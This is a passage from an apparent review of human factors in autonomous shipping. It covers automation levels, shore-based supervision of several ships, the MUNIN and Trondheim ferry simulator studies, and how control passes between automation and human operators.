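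At level 3, the person also has to take over when doing so is hardest. Automation tends to fail suddenly and in complicated conditions, because it cannot handle them. The person gets little warning and has had no part in how the situation developed. Frizell and Weir think that on a long drive, a car at this level probably lacks the human safeguard it is supposed to have.

At Level 4, the supervisor no longer has to monitor the system. Frizell and Weir consider this workable in principle for cars, because a car can detect in advance that it is about to leave the roads where it may drive itself, then warn the driver, or pull over if the driver is not ready. A warship in combat cannot plan its handovers this way, because battle damage may require a person immediately, in a situation that has no defined correct response. That person may not have been following events, may be out of practice,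 and may have the task only as a secondary duty.

They also see a paradox in level 4. Automation that can work alone only for short periods saves little labour, but if it can work alone most of the time, the crew loses the experience needed to take over from it.

That leaves two arrangements. Either a person stays in control with the automation's help, at levels 0 to 2, or the automation performs a complete, bounded task at level 5 and nobody expects a person to step in. Level 5 automation can still fail, so designers would have to choose tasks that the ship can do without for a time, or tasks in which failure is so unlikely that the benefits outweigh the risk. The crew might have a backup mode, but Frizell and Weir expect a small crew with little experience of it to have limited success.

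Designers can also create level 3 by accident when they cut the crew. Frizell and Weir describe a team leader with several operators, each controlling one subtask at level 2 or below. The designers then automate two of these jobs and replace the two operators with one who only monitors. If a shared cause, such as a power failure, disrupts both jobs, that operator could face two problems at once with no recent practice in either job. The arrangement is obvious in a diagram of one small team, but Frizell and Weir think it is harder to spot in a complex system, especially if the designers believe they have achieved level 4 or 5.

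More automation does not necessarily fix this. If a system goes offline and a second automatic system restores it, nobody needs to intervene. If the second system fails, the person has to step in later, with more damage to deal with and without the understanding that an earlier start would have given. Frizell and Weir call this making the human the third line of defence. A ship moving at 10 knots covers half a nautical mile during three minutes of failed automatic restarts.

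They do not discuss calling the person when the recovery starts, which is the obvious remedy. IMO partly provides for this by listing alerts for when a ship detects that it needs to enter a fallback state, and for when a critical system is about to leave its operational design domain. An early call gives the person time to investigate while the automation is still attempting the recovery. However, many early calls would turn out to be unnecessary, which could teach people to ignore them.

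### Where the argument is weaker

Frizell and Weir present no experiment or accident data, and much of their reasoning is by analogy with cars. Rødseth, Nordahl and Hoem point out in *Characterization of autonomy in merchant ships* that ships are larger, slower and fewer than cars, and that their accidents may be more severe. The possible severity supports Frizell and Weir's caution, but the lower speed weakens their objection to level 4 because a ship in open water can often call for help well before the danger arrives.

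The small number of ships makes level 5 hard to evaluate. Frizell and Weir argue that people should judge automation by its overall record, citing self-driving cars' lower crash rate per distance travelled. Ships have no comparable record, and building one would be slow. If n voyages pass without a failure, the failure rate per voyage is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n. Showing that a function fails on fewer than one voyage in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 failure-free voyages. Twenty ships making ten voyages a year each would need 15 years, and a software update partway through might make the earlier voyages poor evidence.

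Level 5 may be unachievable for critical functions in any case. Rødseth and Wennersberg give six reasons to doubt full autonomy, but four concern whole ships: owners change a ship's instructions, the law requires a captain, ships are valuable, and current rules assume human help. Frizell and Weir propose only bounded tasks, so these four largely don't apply to their argument. The other two also apply to single functions: components eventually fail and someone has to restore them, and if an operator is available anyway, leaving complex situations to that person is usually cheaper than automating them all.

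The MASS Code also makes Frizell and Weir's advice harder for merchant ships to follow, because it requires people to be always able and prepared to take over autonomous functions. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, analysed a draft of the Code and found that this requirement seems to contradict its definition of autonomy. She questions whether a fully autonomous function can exist in practice under the Code. The Code does not apply to warships, so a navy is freer to follow the advice than a cargo company.

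Complex emergent problems are even harder to reconcile with Frizell and Weir's position. In the channel, the power management system did its own bounded task correctly, and this helped put the ship in danger. Making each system more independent would not prevent such problems and might make them more common. Frizell and Weir accept that systems can fail while working as programmed, and that a human would then need to put things right. But someone who has left the generators alone for years because they are at level 5 is poorly prepared to do so.

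Their advice against levels 3 and 4 is also not absolute. They write that anyone who will ever have to take over needs training, experience, and enough time and resources to develop situation awareness. Most of their objections would not apply to a level 4 system that met these conditions.

### Planning for enough time

Rødseth and Wennersberg turn the need for time into a rule. They call their approach constrained autonomy: the automation runs a function alone only while it can still give a person enough warning. The condition is

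T_DL > T_MR

where T_DL is the shortest time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it will not need a person, and T_MR is the longest time a person needs to gain enough situation awareness to take control safely. While the condition holds, the supervisor can do other things. When it no longer holds, someone must watch continuously. Like Frizell and Weir, they want to avoid having a person monitor one ship for hours while nothing happens, but their solution is to plan the handover instead of ruling it out.

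Rødseth and Wennersberg think that less than a minute is very likely to be enough for an operator in a remote centre to respond. They base this partly on experiments in which seven seconds seemed to be enough for car drivers. For a crew asleep at night with no backup ashore, they suggest 20 minutes, which they think may be feasible in fair weather on the open sea with a good long-range radar. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each close 10 nautical miles in that time, so the automation would have to detect the other ship and recognise the risk from further away than that to leave time for a turn.

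The economic argument for this approach is that the automation can be simpler. Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, suggest that autonomous ships may have better prospects than self-driving cars among conventional traffic, because people can deal with situations the automation handles badly. Rødseth is an author of all three papers cited here in favour of constrained autonomy, so they are not three independent assessments.

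### Leaving the bridge unmanned in the open ocean

In June 2026, four shipping industry companies agreed to study a version of this idea, a "conditional unmanned bridge", according to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026). The test case is a 325,000-deadweight-tonne ore carrier that spends much of its time on long ocean passages. The bridge would be empty only under defined low-risk conditions, and officers would run it for the rest of the voyage.

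Polaris Shipping, the ship's owner, will use data from its fleet to set the boundary between human and automated operation, including how quickly crews respond. Avikus will define how the navigation system should work, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries will identify changes to the ship's design, and the ship certifier ABS will review safety and compliance with the rules. The companies have so far only agreed to do the study, and there are no results yet.

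The B0 | BZERO project is a precedent for this idea. According to *Learning to Swim*, it aimed for a bridge that needs no watch for eight hours on a ship that still has a crew. Avikus expects the unmanned bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code. Avikus has a commercial interest in this prediction, but DNV also expects more limited functions to spread well before fully autonomous international shipping does. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* lists saving labour hours as a potential benefit besides safety.

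This is level 4 on Frizell and Weir's scale, but several of their objections are weaker here. Nobody has to watch a display on which little happens. Navigation is the officers' main job, and they would still practise it near coasts and in ports, where traffic is usually heavier. Light traffic elsewhere makes an urgent handover less likely, though a sudden loss of steering or power could still require one.

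If Polaris measures response times with crews on normal watches, its figures will be too short to apply to a ship with an empty bridge. An officer who is already on the bridge can look out of the window within seconds, but one who is asleep has to wake up, reach the bridge, let their eyes adjust to the dark and work out what is happening.

The timing rule also works only if the automation can detect that it needs help. Chan's autopilot could not, because its heading was false. An unmanned bridge would need software that checks the gyrocompass against independent sources, such as the magnetic compass and the ship's satellite position. This would be demanding, but an officer on watch does not reliably catch this fault either, since most of Chan's participants missed it on a manned bridge.

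## What changes when the supervisor is ashore

An officer who climbs to an unmanned bridge can look out of the window, feel the ship roll and telephone the engine room. A supervisor ashore has only what the ship measures and sends. The supervisor's job can range from passive monitoring to direct control, according to *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025). Throughout that range, it depends on sensors, the selection and compression of data aboard, a communication link, displays and the supervisor's own interpretation. Information can be lost or delayed at every step.

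### From the ship to the screen

If a bearing in the bow thruster is wearing out, an engineer aboard might notice the heat coming from the compartment. A supervisor ashore will learn of it only if a sensor in the compartment registers temperature or vibration. The European MUNIN project's concept ship had daylight and infrared cameras, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, but lookout cameras would not show a worn thruster bearing. Without the right sensor, the first cue may be that the ship turns sluggishly, which has many possible causes.

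Sensors also fail, and a faulty sensor can make a working machine appear to have failed. For *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis on remotely operated ships, Lynch (2025) interviewed operators and other specialists about when they trust such systems. One interviewee said that when an engine temperature reading spikes on an ordinary ship, the officer phones the engineer, who goes to look and may find that only the sensor has broken. On an uncrewed ship, the interviewee said, the operator has to believe the reading or work out from other readings why it is wrong.

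The ship's computer then selects what to send and how prominently to report it. *Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes how, for MUNIN, six nautical officers helped to identify 145 items of information, which the designers sorted into nine groups. Each group had a flag that stayed green until a value crossed a preset threshold and the ship could not correct it. This spares the supervisor many unimportant alerts but hides gradual drift, so the flag for a slowly warming bearing stays green until most of the warning time has gone. Compressing video and sound similarly discards fine detail, such as a distant small boat or a faint knock.

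The link itself is usually a mixture. Xiang, Blanco-Davis and colleagues, in *A systematic literature review of Human-Machine Cooperation in Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, describe satellites for long range, supplemented near the coast by VHF radio, 5G and AIS, the system by which ships broadcast their identity and position. Any delay makes the displayed position wrong by

d = v × t

where v is the ship's speed and t is the age of the data. At 10 knots, two seconds amounts to about 10 metres and a minute to about 300. A minute's delay hardly matters for a worn bearing, but in a narrow channel it could hide a grounding. Commands need time to travel back as well, so someone steering by joystick is correcting a position that the ship has already left.

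Communication delay disrupts remote steering more than it disrupts sending instructions. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes a Nissan scheme for road vehicles in which an operator draws a path around an obstacle and the car then drives it. A ship's supervisor could likewise send a new waypoint and leave the steering to the ship.

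A stopped link is more dangerous than a slow one because a frozen display of a steady ship looks much like a live one. Lynch's interviewees wanted the screen to show how old the information was. Some also described lost connections that ended in collisions with navigation buoys. Hansa (2021) reports a proposal to use a digital twin, a computer model of the ship, to keep the operator in the loop during a total loss of communication. That would help during an uneventful stretch of the voyage, but a twin that has received no data about the thruster's bearing will keep showing a healthy thruster. Deliberate interference with the link is a further risk.

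The data sent ashore has to fit on the operator's displays. A MUNIN operator had dashboards, an electronic chart, radar, a weather chart and a conning display, which shows how the ship is moving and steering. A coloured flag is enough to raise an alarm, but diagnosis can be slow if the operator has to go through several layers of display to find a thruster's temperature.

Finally, the supervisor has to form a mental picture of the ship at sea from the readings. Mariners have "ship sense", a feel for how the vessel is moving and how it will respond, which they build from its motion, the view and the instruments. Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015), in *From desk to field*, point out that an operator ashore has to get nearly all of this by looking at screens. Cross-checking helps, and Lynch's interviewees did it often, for instance by looking for an AIS target where the radar showed one. Once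 the ship was over the horizon, though, they could check digital information only against other digital information.

### The MUNIN trials

MUNIN, which ran from 2012 to 2015, was one of the first projects to put experienced seafarers in a mock-up of a shore control centre. Each operator watched six simulated bulk carriers. A yellow flag meant that a ship needed attention, and a red flag meant that it needed immediate action. The operator could respond from the workstation or ask a coordinator (MUNIN's term was "supervisor") for help, and the coordinator could call in a captain or an engineer. For delicate manoeuvres, the operator and captain moved to a separate room with a joystick and a projected chart.

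Man and colleagues studied five people over two days: four master mariners and a ship's engineer, who had spent between 3 and 18 years at sea. The mariners took turns as operator and captain, and a member of the project played the coordinator. There were five scenarios:

- a failed injection pump in the engine
- a water overflow, also in the engine
- another ship that did not give way as the collision regulations required
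- heavy weather, in which a yellow flag turned red and the weather-routing software failed
- a passage through a channel to an anchorage, where a crew boarded and took control.

Many of the problems were in perception. Sometimes no alarm appeared when one should have, and one operator missed an alarm while busy with several tasks. Others said they would probably miss any alarm that made no sound. Alarms also came late because the thresholds were unsuitable, and one participant said events moved fast without any "sense of the urgency". Man and colleagues argue that thresholds that work on a bridge may be wrong ashore. An officer of the watch has usually been following a situation before the alarm goes off, whereas the operator ashore may only start thinking about it then. They wanted alarms to show which way a value was heading as well as its colour.

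The team also lost time in the collision scenario. In an engine scenario, the operator soon realised that the fault was beyond his competence and asked for the engineer. In the collision scenario, the operator thought he could handle the situation and later admitted that he had called the captain late. The rules did not specify when he had to call. The captain, who was supposed to make the final decision, arrived knowing nothing about the situation and had to learn about it from the operator and the shared displays as the ships drew closer. Man and colleagues call the captain the weakest link in the team's awareness. This resembles da Luz's capability gap, since the person with the responsibility had the least information.

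Operators relied on the automation partly because they had six ships to watch, which left them little choice but to wait for it to flag problems. They found the flags hard to verify. Participants asked for cameras and sound from the ship so that they could see the real situation.

The trials give reason to doubt the design, but they are weaker grounds for estimating how often people would fail. Only five people took part, each with about an hour of individual practice, and some of the software was unfinished. One participant said that the system "creates panic", which may have been due to remote supervision itself or to the unfinished prototype.

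MUNIN's own final report is more positive. MacKinnon and colleagues tested the claim that an operator would have time to take direct control and avoid a ship about 4 nautical miles away. They list it as "not declined", meaning that the tests did not refute it. This is weak support, because the tests had so few participants and no stated pass mark. They rejected the claim that the remote manoeuvring system allowed safe and exact ship handling. They put this down mainly to operators not knowing well enough how the ship handled and to the system's limited functions. The simulation also had a delay of about two seconds, but they did not evaluate its effect.

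Later work weakens the idea that better equipment alone would solve the problem. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* (Man and colleagues, 2018) tested six participants on a prototype built on a complete ship's bridge system, and problems remained even with components that the researchers assumed to be reliable. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) summarises that study as finding that standard charts, radar and cameras, moved ashore without adaptation, reduced situation awareness, slowed decisions and increased automation bias. Participants again had difficulty verifying information, and without specific rules they disagreed about what counted as safe. The study therefore repeated the main earlier findings on perception and rules, though with a similarly tiny group.

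### One person, several ships

A supervisor who divides an hour equally among six ships has ten minutes for each, less the time it takes to remember what that ship was doing. Every switch is a small interruption, like those that hurt the performance of the students in van der Kleij's study, and a supervisor of six ships would be recovering from one nearly all the time.

A supervisor of similar ships can also mistake one ship's state for another's. Suppose two sister ships are crossing the same fjord in opposite directions, and the supervisor has just confirmed that one has both generators running. A power warning from the other may then seem to be a false alarm. Or the supervisor may diagnose the problem correctly but send the command to the wrong ship. Such mix-ups are plausible, but neither the MUNIN reports nor the next study includes a count of them.

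Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues (2023), in *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation*, recorded where people looked while supervising three cargo ships in a simulated crossing of the Oslofjord. All eight participants had trained as navigators, and four were working in vessel traffic services, which are similar to air traffic control. The crossing took place in haze and lasted about 12 minutes. The researchers had recorded it beforehand, so participants could only say what they would have done.

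Of the six participants with usable eye-tracking data, five spent roughly 60% to 90% of their time looking at the map, which showed all three ships, and the sixth slightly preferred the onboard video. Then a leisure craft came onto a collision course with one of the ships. Participants noticed the danger on the map and turned to the ship's video to confirm it, but the craft was not visible there. Five of the six concentrated their gaze around the two vessels involved.

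Høstmark and colleagues suggest that this may be attention tunnelling, in which a person concentrates on one thing and stops monitoring the rest. It may also have been sensible, since a ship on a collision course deserves most of the attention. At the end of the exercise, another of the three ships failed to slow down and hit the dock at 10 knots. The number of participants who anticipated this could have helped to settle the question, but the paper does not report it.

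The evidence on workload is similarly thin. Saghafian and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues in which one operator managed two ships. Experience and time of day affected performance, but task difficulty made little difference. Experienced operators reported less workload but took longer, which Saghafian and colleagues interpret as caution. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* reports that performance fell when people supervised three vessels instead of one.

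Simultaneous problems are what really limit the number of ships. Suppose each ship needs its supervisor's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of n ships need it at a given moment is

P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ − n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

With three ships, clashes occur about 0.7% of the time, or ten minutes a day. With six, they occur about 3.3% of the time, or 47 minutes a day, so doubling the fleet makes them more than four times as common. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because ships in the same fjord meet the same fog, and ships with the same software may misread it in the same way.

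MUNIN tested overlapping problems in an extra session in May 2015. Alerts came from one or two ships at a time, with radio calls as a distraction. MacKinnon and colleagues thought the participants generally did well and prioritised sensibly, though the parallel events demanded more of their attention. The formal verdict on whether one operator could manage six ships during two simultaneous events was "inconclusive", because the team had analysed only part of the data.

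### Who is in the chair today

The companies running such centres have moved more slowly than MUNIN imagined. Massterly, a joint venture of Wilhelmsen and Kongsberg Maritime, looks after the *Yara Birkeland* and the grocery company ASKO's two electric ships, the *Marit* and the *Therese*, from a centre in Norway. Its Chief-to-Shore project is moving a technical job from the ships to the centre. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports approval for one ship in July 2025, two ships per operator from October, and a trial with three from February 2026.

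Kongsberg describes the post as the chief engineer's role, which already involves a lot of monitoring of control systems. This is far from one person navigating three empty ships. Bridge crews were still aboard during the first three-ship shift, and the technician ashore, Kenneth Vestly, said "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". His remark is encouraging about teamwork, but the trial still had people aboard who could go and look. The *Yara Birkeland* was once due to sail unmanned in 2019. Its crew has gone from five to three, and Kongsberg expects it to fall to two when the technician moves ashore.

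The pressure to add ships is mainly economic. In July 2026, Krogness reported in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that the *Marit* still had two people aboard while awaiting final approval. The researchers she interviewed want one shore crew to oversee several cargo ships. In their design, the screens normally show only the most critical information but expand to a full view of any ship that has a problem. If several ships have problems at once, another shore crew takes over some of the responsibility.

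That is better than leaving one operator to cope, but the second crew, like MUNIN's captain, starts without having followed the situation. The arrangement also works only if the second crew is free, which is least likely when one storm or software fault affects the whole fleet.

### What a shore centre can do better

A small crew at sea has only the expertise aboard. A shore centre can keep an experienced engineer on call for many ships, and in MUNIN's engine scenario the operator quickly turned to that engineer. One chief engineer in Roberts's interviews worked for three long days on a single fault. Ashore, that engineer could have handed over to a colleague and gone home to sleep, though someone would still have had to reach the ship to repair it.

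Better rest may be the most underrated advantage of supervising from shore. MacKinnon and colleagues imagine a chain of centres around the world, each controlling a ship during its own daylight hours, so that nobody works a night shift. Li's finding that time of day affected performance gives the idea some support. However, every voyage would require several extra transfers of control.

Work ashore also fits better with family life and is open to people who could not serve aboard, such as some wheelchair users. Krogness cites a 2021 industry forecast that shipping would be short of about 89,000 officers by 2026, so wider recruitment matters.

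The clearest benefit is that people ashore are out of danger if an uncrewed ship burns or sinks. But no one is aboard to smell smoke or use an extinguisher. Lynch cites a 2017 analysis of past accidents by Wróbel and colleagues, who expected crewless ships to have fewer navigational accidents but suggested that other accidents, such as fires and structural failures, might increase.

### Predicting errors before the centre exists

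Before they build the controls, designers would like to know what operators will get wrong. Lynch tried to predict such errors for an uncrewed vessel carrying out an environmental survey beyond the operator's line of sight. She began with hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal into smaller and smaller tasks. She drew on training material, design documents and observations of software tests. Three specialists who had operated the prototype reviewed the result.

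Of the 421 operations the analysis produced, only 55 belonged to a normal survey, and 71% of those were checks. The other 366 operations were responses to something abnormal. In this analysis, the operator mostly watches the vessel, and nearly all the skilled work comes when something goes wrong.

Lynch then analysed the operations with SHERPA, a method that matches each type of task with the errors people typically make in it. The analysis identified 510 possible errors: 323 in actions, 89 in checks, 60 in selections, 29 in communication and 9 in retrieving information. The most common type, with 166 errors, was failing to do something, such as take manual control. This was followed by doing the right thing to the wrong object, such as changing the speed instead of the heading (89), and leaving out a check (76). The analysis covered one vessel, and a fleet would add more objects that an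 operator could act on by mistake.

Ratings of likelihood and seriousness came from the system's documents. About 94% of the errors were unlikely and none was highly likely, but 77 could affect the vessel's safety. Lynch set aside the errors that were both unlikely and minor, grouped the rest into 46 key errors and proposed changes to the interface for each. These are some of them:

| Predicted error | Proposed remedy |
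|---|---|
| Not checking the vessel's health after a warning that it is not following commands | A more noticeable alert and a prompt to check |
| Changing the speed instead of the heading | Well-separated, clearly labelled controls |
| Changing speed or heading the wrong way | A request to confirm before the command goes out |
| Not taking manual control to avoid a collision | Warnings that escalate as the risk grows |
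| Missing a navigation fault in the fault list | The most critical faults at the top, grouped by system |
| Not telling the centre's supervisor that the position is inaccurate | The same alert on the supervisor's screen |

Each remedy is reasonable by itself, but the whole set might not be. Many of the 46 add a prompt or a stronger alert, and an operator with several ships might get so many that they start ignoring them. Having to confirm a change of heading guards against a slip, but it also delays the change when a collision is close. Someone would have to test the remedies together.

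The method misses some problems as well. Lynch points out that it did not identify loss of communication, because the vessel enters a safe mode by itself and the operator can do little. It also starts from a list of known tasks. The problem in the channel example has no procedure, so no task analysis would contain the step the supervisor gets wrong.

### How little anyone has tried at sea

Such prediction is typical of the field. In *A systematic review of human-AI interaction in autonomous ship systems*, Veitch and Alsos (2022) examined 42 studies of human supervision and control and concluded that operators actively keep autonomous ships safe and are more than a backup. The most common tools for assessing risk were Bayesian networks, which link causes and effects by probabilities, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe commands in a model of who controls what. Both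 can be used before a system exists. According to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), there is little historical data on autonomous ships, these tools only partly make up for that lack, and the results still need empirical validation.

Observations of people are scarcer. Saghafian and colleagues looked for empirical work from 2013 to 2025 on human factors in maritime automation and found only eight papers that met their criteria, some of which concerned pilots or traffic services. The studies described above of people supervising several ships all took place in simulators.

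Small trials with real vessels have begun. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five participants on shore overrode a research vessel over a 5G connection during a live trial. The researchers asked them to imagine being a captain responsible for ten ferries, but the trial did not involve a real fleet.

Massterly's three ships are in daily service, and the crews still aboard can provide an independent record of what the technician ashore missed. No simulator has such a record from a working ship, so it would be worth collecting before the crews leave.

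## Handing control between the automation and people

As long as the *Yara Birkeland* and ASKO's ships carry crews, someone aboard can take the controls quickly. Once the crews leave, control has to pass from software to a person ashore, who may be watching another ship when the problem starts. The transfer has to make clear who is steering and finish while there is still time to act.

### Who is in control in each mode

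The international vocabulary standard for autonomous ships, ISO/TS 23860, gives a remote operation centre four operating modes, which *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* describes roughly as follows:

| Mode | What the operator does | Who or what controls the ship from moment to moment |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic control | Gives instructions to a whole fleet, such as a plan for saving fuel | Each ship's automation |
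| Tactical control | Changes one ship's route or speed | The automation, following the new instructions |
| Direct control | Commands the ship's functions, overriding the automation | The operator |
| Monitoring | Watches the ship, its automation and its surroundings for anything unusual | The automation |

Under the MASS Code, the human master remains responsible in all four modes, including those in which software steers. In *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience*, Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones describe the operator and the navigation system as sharing responsibilities while control of the ship passes between them in either direction. Software can't be held accountable for an accident, so in practice this means dividing the tasks.

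Several modes can apply at once. For example, when a ship with a small crew aboard enters a harbour where berthing is difficult, the automation may steer while an operator ashore controls the bow thruster and a crew member looks after the engine. This can work well, but only if everyone knows who controls which function.

In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares reduce the modes to two, remote supervision and remote control. They also distinguish a backup operator, who follows the navigational information and decides whether to take over, from a passive operator, who stands by until the system requests help. Standing by takes less attention, which makes it easier to supervise several ships, but a passive operator offers no protection against problems the system has not detected.

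### Handover and takeover

A handover is a transfer of control that the automation starts because it has detected a problem. It has seven steps:

1. The software detects a situation that it cannot handle and sends an alert.
2. The operator notices the alert and sees which ship it concerns.
3. The operator opens that ship's displays and reaches its controls.
4. The operator works out what is happening and what the automation is already doing about it.
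5. The operator decides whether to let the automation continue, give it new instructions or take direct control.
6. If direct control is necessary, the operator switches the mode, checks that the switch has worked and gives a command.
7. The ship responds, and the operator checks that the response is the right one.

A takeover is a transfer of control that a person starts after detecting a problem, without an alert. The operator has to spot the problem on the displays and also conclude that the automation is not going to deal with it. For example, if a fishing boat crosses ahead and the ship holds its course, the software may be about to turn, or it may not have detected the boat. Waiting to find out uses up the time needed to intervene, but stepping in at once may interrupt a good manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues list the corresponding errors: taking over unnecessarily, failing to take over,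 and taking over at the wrong time.

Their review sets out four ways in which an intervention can unfold, plus one in which it never starts:

| Who detects the problem | The automation's proposal | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The operator approves it | The automation carries it out |
| The system | The operator rejects it | The operator acts manually |
| The system | There is none | The operator acts manually |
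| Only the operator | There is none | The operator acts manually |
| Nobody | There is none | The hazard remains |

When the operator approves a proposal, only the decision passes to a person. Approval is the quickest course, which makes it tempting under pressure, but according to the review, operators may accept an unsuitable plan because they have an incomplete picture or look only for evidence that supports it. Rejecting a proposal is probably the slowest course, because the operator has to understand the situation, find the flaw in the plan and devise a better one after the software has used some of the available time.

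The review's procedure also includes two pauses. After the alarm, the system has a fixed period to recover by itself. Later, the operator decides what to do but consults a group leader before acting. Both pauses can prevent a needless or mistaken intervention, but they slow the transfer of control. Frizell and Weir criticised the wait for automatic recovery because it makes the human the third line of defence.

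### Losing track of the mode

An operator who is wrong about the current mode may give commands that have no effect or an unexpected one. The Watchkeeper pilot made this kind of mistake by commanding an abort when the aircraft was already aborting. At sea, an operator might press the button for manual control just as the link drops. If the display shows manual mode because the operator requested it, they may move the joystick for some time before realising that the automation is still steering. A safer display would show only the mode the ship has confirmed, with the time of confirmation.

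Handovers can go wrong in more ways when more people are involved. A crew member and an operator ashore may each believe that the other is steering, or both may try to steer. Someone supervising three ships may turn to one and forget that another is still in manual mode.

The transfer back to the automation has its own risks. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the operator repeats the cycle of analysis and action until the problem is solved, and the ship then returns from remote control to supervision. Now suppose an operator has steered half a mile off the planned route to get round some fishing boats. If the software still has the old route, it may turn the ship straight back towards them when the operator switches to automatic. Before giving back control, the operator therefore needs to check three things:

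- The original problem is over.
- The ship is within the conditions that its automation can handle.
- The route makes sense from the ship's present position.

The operator should then watch the automation's first few actions, because an error in the new route would show up there.

### Fitting the steps into the time available

A transfer of control is safe only if all its steps fit into the time before harm occurs:

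t_notice + t_reach + t_understand + t_decide + t_ship < T

Here T is the time from the alert to the harm, and t_ship is the time the ship takes to respond, so the person has a time budget of T − t_ship. The other terms are the times a person needs to notice the alert, reach the controls, understand the situation and decide what to do. In a takeover there is no alert, so T is measured from when the problem could first be noticed, and t_notice may be by far the largest term.

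Suppose an alert sounds three minutes before a collision, and the ship needs two minutes to turn clear. The supervisor has 60 seconds to respond. If they take 5 seconds to notice the alert, 10 to open the right ship's controls, 60 to understand the situation and 15 to decide, the turn starts 30 seconds too late. Deciding instantly would save only 15 seconds, so the ship would still collide. An alert one minute earlier would have given the supervisor enough time.

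Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, says that whether an operator needs "six seconds or six minutes" to take over depends on how complex the situation is and how far out of the loop the operator is. An officer who has been following events from the bridge may be ready in seconds, while someone who has been busy with another ship will more likely need minutes.

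His solution is to plan for the difference with "operator readiness levels". Each level has a maximum response time and a set number of ships. A shift would mix levels, alternating port entrances and busy waters with quieter stretches of ocean. The automation would also receive the operator's current level, so if the operator might take five minutes to respond, the ship could call for help earlier than it would under continuous watch.

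Even with a schedule, an operator may be less ready than the level implies, for example because they are tired or dealing with an unexpected problem on another ship.

### The ferry experiment in Trondheim

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on what makes intervention harder. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) examines collision data from the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

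The 32 participants supervised a simulated version of the *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology designed to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. The researchers varied five factors, each with two settings:

- Skill: 16 participants were licensed navigators and 16 regularly played video games.
- Monitoring time: participants watched the automation for 5 or 30 minutes before the problem arose.
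- Number of vessels: they supervised one ferry or three.
- Available time: the collision would follow 20 or 60 seconds after the start of the hazard.
- Decision support: it was either available or not. In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, this meant an on-screen warning that asked the operator to take over.

Each participant completed a handover and then a takeover. As the handover came first, any difference between the two could partly reflect practice.

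The collision scenario was a small example of an emergent problem. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass, as designed. This put the ferry in the path of a second boat, and the automation could handle only one boat at a time. The second boat travelled at about 5 knots, so it started roughly 50 metres away in the 20-second version and 150 metres away in the 60-second version.

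These are the shares of participants who took control before the collision, according to Cheng and colleagues:

| Available time | Ferries supervised | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | One or three | 100% | 100% |
| 20 seconds | One | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | Three | 75% | 0% |

When each combination of conditions is weighted equally, the share of late takeovers rose from 0% with 60 seconds available to 38% with 20 seconds. It rose from 6% with one ferry to 31% with three, and removing the warning raised it by the same amount. All three factors had statistically significant effects on takeover time (p < 0.0001 for available time, p = 0.035 for the number of ferries and p = 0.007 for the warning).

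The factors depended on each other more than the averages suggest. With 60 seconds, neither the extra ferries nor the missing warning made anyone late. With 20 seconds, either one alone made a quarter of the participants late, and the two together made everyone late. A risk model that gave each factor a fixed multiplier would represent this interaction poorly.

The percentages are rough, and the ranking of the factors is more trustworthy than the exact sizes of their effects. The 32 people were spread over eight combinations, an average of four in each, so one person could change a figure by 25 points. Cheng and colleagues mention ten sessions in which the collision came before the takeover, whereas equal groups of four would give six.

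Traffic may also explain some of the effect of supervising three ferries. Participants with three ferries had 15 other boats on the canal to watch, while those with one ferry had fewer than ten.

Taking control in time did not ensure a safe outcome. Cheng and colleagues rated a takeover as adequate only if both boats were more than about 15 metres away, the combined length of the ferry and a boat, when the participant took control. With 60 seconds available, every participant took control in time but only 69% of takeovers were adequate, and with 20 seconds, about 20% were adequate. In three sessions, the ferry collided after the participant had taken control.

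Veitch and colleagues found that half an hour of monitoring made participants more bored but had only minor effects on their performance. It did not significantly affect takeover time (p = 0.16). After taking control in the 60-second version, 33% of those who had monitored for 30 minutes kept well clear of both boats, compared with 25% of those who had monitored for five, but the groups were far too small to suggest that boredom helps. The results are reassuring about short spells of monitoring but provide little evidence about a four-hour watch. The researchers also required participants to keep watching the screens and made sure they could see and hear the request to take over, so the experiment largely excluded operators who had stopped paying attention.

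Gamers and navigators performed about equally well, with almost no difference in takeover time (p = 0.99). Steering a small, slow ferry by joystick is close to what gamers already do, and it gives navigators little chance to use their knowledge of how heavy ships behave. The result therefore doesn't show that a remote operation centre can do without seafarers. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing the components of experience separately, such as knowledge of navigation and familiarity with the interface.

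They also advise setting different times for other vessels and waterways. In an ordinary shipping lane, 60 seconds could be far too short, because a large ship may barely have begun to turn by then.

### Calling the master to the bridge

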